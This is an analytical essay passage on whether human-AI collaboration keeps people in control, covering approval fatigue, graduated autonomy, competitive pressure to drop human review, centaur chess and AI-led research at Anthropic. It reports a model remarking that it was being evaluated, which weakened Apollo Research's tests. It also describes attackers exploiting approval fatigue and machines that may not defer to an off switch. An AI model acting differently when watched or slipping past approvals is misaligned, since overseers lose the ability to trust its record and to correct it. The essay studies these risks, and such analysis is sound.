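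Designers therefore have to choose which decisions to reserve for people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes how companies and governments do this. Under Singapore's framework for agents, people should approve high-stakes and irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything beyond limits the user has set. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

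Systems built for joint work can leave important decisions to people, but calling a system collaborative doesn't ensure that it does. The US research plan counted an AI that acts in place of a person as one form of collaboration.

### Can people use the power they have?

The experiments on reliance and oversight support the claim that collaboration research makes AI safer only when people have their own evidence, enough time and skill, and cases that are easier for them than for the AI. Human control depends on catching the AI's errors, so a company that improves only its overseers' average accuracy may unknowingly make them worse at catching those errors.

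Companies that sell agents have seen a related problem called approval fatigue, in which users who get used to confirmation prompts start approving actions without checking them. According to Casper and Mindermann, Anthropic and Perplexity told the US government that this is a core vulnerability. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to cause this fatigue on purpose, or to write harmless-looking summaries that exploit people's tendency to trust machines.

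One proposed remedy is graduated autonomy, in which an agent needs fewer approvals as it proves reliable. This would save human attention for the cases that need it. The approach makes sense for common errors but is less convincing for rare disasters. If an agent completes 1,000 similar tasks without a serious failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would probably not have shown up yet.

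The record is weaker still if an agent behaves differently when it detects a test. Casper and Mindermann report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, often saw Claude Opus 4.6 remark that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. It is therefore risky to give an AI more freedom after a good year, as an employer might do with a human worker, if the AI may have recognised that it was being tested.

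### The competition argument

Even if people can oversee AI well, they may not keep that role. Gwern argues that agents will tend to replace tools because a person who checks each step slows the process down. The argument is based on Amdahl's law from computing, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts take up more of the time.

Suppose a project involves nine days of work that an agent could do and one day of human review.

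| Speed of the agent's part | Agent's part | Review | Total | Speed-up from dropping the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 9 days | 1 day | 10 days | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 0.9 days | 1 day | 1.9 days | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.09 days | 1 day | 1.09 days | 12 times |

The review takes the same time in every row, but the temptation to drop it becomes much stronger. A firm might even accept an AI that is worse in other ways to get that speed. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm can't stay profitable with many people in the loop. In 2012, faulty software at one such firm, Knight Capital, lost more than $400 million in under an hour.

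Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an AI that can act can choose which data to learn from and which experiments to run. An agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back. The argument also covers only performance, and a company might reasonably choose a slightly worse system that is much easier to stop.

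*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the competition argument from firms to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, this incentive weakens, and anyone who refuses to hand tasks over to AI risks losing out to those who don't. This can happen without any AI rebelling. The argument resembles Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap, but here people lose bargaining power in politics and culture as well as over wages.

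### What happened to human-computer chess teams

Chess is the favourite example on both sides. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mix of people and computers, two amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a good way of working with the machine mattered more than strength at chess.

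Gwern describes how the human role then shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters left most of the play to the programs and picked among their suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, even ones as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. By the time of the essay, people mainly prepared opening moves for their programs to use.

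Gwern gives no game records to support the 2007 date, and there is some evidence against it. The technology writer Kevin Kelly reported that in a 2014 tournament, teams of people and computers won 53 games while computers alone won 42. But those totals don't show how many of each kind of entrant took part, so they can't settle whether people were still helping. Today, top correspondence chess players, who are allowed to use programs, draw nearly all their games, so any help from a person would rarely show in the results.

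The change happened because a better program leaves fewer errors for a person to correct. The same reasoning applies to the radiologist and the stronger image reader. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is a purely destination-focused task. It provides little evidence about work where people have to decide what is worth doing, and nobody needed to overrule a chess program to prevent harm.

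### How much of its own research Claude leads

AI research is a more relevant test because it involves choosing research directions as well as pursuing them, and a mistake can affect every later model. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of this work at Anthropic, under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind that figure, so it deserves some caution.

The pressure Gwern describes is already visible. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company, which Anthropic calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) also shows that AI is improving quickly at research tasks. On a test of reproducing the results of published papers, AI's success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to the limit of what the test can measure fifteen months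 later.

Even so, people at Anthropic may still be in control. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures the company considers possible: progress stalls, people keep control of the direction while AI does most of the work, or AI improves itself without them. Anthropic thinks it is heading for the second, in which a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000.

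In such a company, each person would direct a hundred people's worth of work. They would have 36 seconds to judge work that would once have taken a person an hour, so they could set goals and check samples but not follow all of the work. Developers are also handing some of the checking to AI, and Casper and Mindermann warn that people may then struggle to understand the oversight system itself.

### What might keep people in place

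Gwern accepts that law and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the move to agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue. How well people keep a role depends on how these restraints work.

**Liability.** A firm that has to pay for its AI's mistakes has a reason to employ someone to catch them. Suppose a reviewer costs $100,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $20 million claim from 1% to 0.4%. She saves the firm an average of $120,000 a year, so it keeps her. If a better model halves both chances, she saves only $60,000 and the firm lets her go. Liability is also weakest against the worst disasters, because a firm can't pay out more than it owns. Casper and Mindermann say that methods for pricing AI agents' failures and assigning responsibility for them are still at an early stage.

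A law can require a human overseer even when employing one costs more than it saves. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will do this for high-risk systems, if regulators insist that the oversight works. But it is partly unclear how regulation applies to a developer's use of AI inside its own company, where Claude does a growing share of the research.

**Customers' preferences.** Doubts about reliability and security are holding back the use of agents, according to Casper and Mindermann. Some customers may therefore pay for human supervision, but they may stop once agents become reliable. A preference for people for their own sake is more durable. Chess fans, for example, still follow human champions even though a phone can beat them. This preference protects work in which the person is part of what customers are buying. It is less likely to protect drug research, because few patients care whether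 a human chose which molecule to test.

Liability and customers' caution both depend on AI making damaging mistakes, so they weaken as AI improves. Regulation can last longer, but a government may relax its rules if it fears its country will fall behind. Only an agreement that binds competitors would reduce the competitive pressure itself. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development.

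### Research on keeping people in charge

Another reply is to make human guidance valuable enough that developers want to keep it. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* proposes studying how people can understand and direct research done by AI agents. Its programme has three parts:

- Infrastructure would give researchers accurate, verifiable records of what the agents did, and a way to redirect them.
- Interfaces would present those records so that a person can understand them and act on them.
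- Frameworks would supply concepts and working practices, such as when to check in and how many agents one person can manage.

According to the agenda, work on amplified oversight treats people as "outmatched" by a more capable AI and studies how other models can help. Human-guided research instead treats people as "blindfolded", meaning that they have the judgement to direct the agents but can't see what the agents are doing.

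The agenda's answer to the objection that people will slow research down is that small errors compound when agents work alone. How much this matters depends on the agents' error rate. If each of 30 successive choices has a 2% chance of a fatal error, only about 55% of projects succeed, and a person who catches half the errors raises that to about 74%. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, 97% succeed without the person and 98.5% with her. Her guidance gives a competitive advantage in the first case but very little in the second, at least if she is there only to catch errors.

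Current agents still seem to need guidance. One researcher who commented on the agenda estimated having to redirect agents to the project's own documentation about a quarter of the time. Another was sceptical, because tools built around the failures of today's models tend to go out of date quickly. This critic argued that agents with good judgement that faithfully did what people wanted wouldn't need special interfaces. The agenda's author conceded that the case for the agenda would be weaker with such agents, but replied that nobody can yet tell when agents have reached that point.

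That is a good reason to do the research, but companies may not use it. The agenda is still a list of studies to run, and no results yet show that guided agents do better research than unguided ones. Such a finding would be the most likely to persuade a company under competitive pressure.

### Capability side effects

Research on collaboration could also make AI more dangerous. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika warned that work meant to improve safety often makes AI more capable in general. Making a model more truthful, for example, may require it to understand the world better, which also helps it with other tasks. They wanted researchers to look for methods that improve safety relative to capability.

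Much of the work on collaboration looks vulnerable to this charge. A model that understands its user's beliefs is more useful to her and better able to manipulate her. An agent that asks good questions and hands work over smoothly will win more customers. Suppose research on collaboration halves the rate of harmful errors per task, but people then use the system for three times as many tasks. The total number of harmful errors rises by half. (A fair comparison would also subtract the errors people would have made on those tasks themselves.)

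Amplified oversight faces the same objection. Casper and Mindermann point out that its methods have uses beyond safety, and that developers could use them to build systems more capable than people can reliably monitor. They caution against "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work with no net safety benefit.

Defenders of this research can reply that usability and oversight need the same tools. A clear record of an agent's decisions saves a manager time and helps an overseer see what to check. A pause button is convenient when the agent misunderstands a request, but it becomes vital if the agent starts deleting files. On this view, research on oversight inevitably makes AI more useful, because people need to understand and direct a system in order to oversee it, and those abilities also make it easier to use.

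The reply is right about the tools, but if a tool makes a product better, companies will probably build it without help from safety researchers. Those researchers contribute most on questions that companies have little reason to study, such as whether a new interface helps people catch planted errors. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* predicts this gap because safety teams in AI companies seldom have the resources for such user studies. It also predicts that its tools will help safety research more than capability research, which it considers easier to automate. This is doubtful because people who build more capable models also follow hunches.

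A practical test is whether the research helps people catch more of an AI model's errors or stop it more reliably when the model itself is held fixed. Holding it fixed matters because scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, as Ren and colleagues found in 2024. Planted-error trials and work on protecting off switches do well on this test. Better models of users have mixed effects, and training agents to work longer without checking in mainly adds capability. The balance of risk therefore varies too much between projects for a single verdict on collaboration research.

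### Central, useful or a distraction

Casper and Mindermann do not give human-AI interaction a separate section. Their main report has four parts, on assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them and making society more resilient. Assistance games appear in the second part and amplified oversight in the third, with a warning that human involvement is essential. A companion report on agents lists human oversight as the last of its ten principles and also makes it a key priority to study how people's oversight changes as they use agents.

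This arrangement suggests that the contributors see collaboration as part of several safety methods, not as a method in itself. It doesn't imply that they think collaboration matters little, because the document doesn't rank its topics.

Stuart Russell, who sat on the document's steering committee, gives one form of collaboration a much more central place. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed rebuilding AI on the idea behind assistance games. If that worked, collaboration would be the basis of human control. But the off-switch games show that a machine may not defer to people if its model of them isn't good enough, and developers don't build today's leading language models around assistance games.

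A more common view is that the work is useful but insufficient. Casper and Mindermann say that all kinds of technical solutions will fall far short without strong policies, and that companies have failed to prevent some incidents that researchers already knew how to avoid. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* assumes that models will eventually become too intelligent for anyone to control, so it aims to help only until then.

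Others think the programme misses the main danger. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Soares's book on superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that engineers can't keep AI a docile tool just by wanting it to be one. Companies are building agents because users want them, and training AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. If that is right, a better interface won't help against a superhuman AI with its own goals, and could do harm by making developers feel more in control than they are.

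These views differ partly on how long people will be able to understand and correct the most capable systems. If people can do so for decades, research on collaboration has time to shape how companies and governments use AI. If they can do so for only a few years, the research could still help people check the work that goes into more powerful systems, but only if developers adopt it almost immediately.
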